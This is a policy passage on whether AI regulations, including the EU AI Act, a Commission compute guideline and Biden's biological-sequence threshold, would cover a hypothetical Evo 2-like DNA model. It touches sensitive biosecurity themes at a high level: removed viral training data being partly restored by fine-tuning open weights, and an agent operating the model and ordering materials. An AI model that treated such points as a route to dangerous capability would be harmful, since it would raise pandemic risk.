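Suppose a laboratory trains a model similar to the Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025), with 40 billion parameters, on 9 trillion bases of DNA. The model learns to predict the next base, and researchers can use it to design new genetic sequences. Its training takes about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, nearly the same as K2-Horizon's first two stages, and uses the same basic objective. Because the training data differ, K2-Horizon can write a letter or fix a program and the DNA model can't.

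| Rule | Does it cover the DNA model? |
| --- | --- |
| The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model | Probably not; it used self-supervision but isn't general |
| Recital 98 | Yes, if read literally; it has over a billion parameters and used self-supervision at scale |
| The Commission's 10^23 guideline | No; it passes the number but generates no language, images or video |
| Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 | No |
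| Biden's special threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Yes, by a factor of about 22, until the order's revocation |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence | No |

The Commission's power to designate dangerous models wouldn't help much, because under Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, it can designate only general-purpose models. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and this model might be one of them.

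None of this shows whether the model is dangerous. If it could help a virologist make a virus spread more easily, it might contribute to a pandemic even though it is narrow and has no autonomy. The model alone couldn't cause one, because the virologist would still need a laboratory, materials and a lot of skill. A chatbot from 2023 might count as general-purpose but be useless for the same task.

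Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Replacing those sequences with harmless ones can make a model much less dangerous without changing the training method, the amount of computation or the model's category. If the parameters are public, somebody could probably restore some of the missing ability with comparatively little further training, which wouldn't change the category either. A test of whether the model can design dangerous viruses would detect the difference if testers repeated it after each modification.

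The test would also need to cover the systems people build around the model. A general AI agent could operate the DNA model, read the scientific literature and order materials from suppliers. The combined system would be general and fairly autonomous, even though the part that designs the virus would still be narrow.
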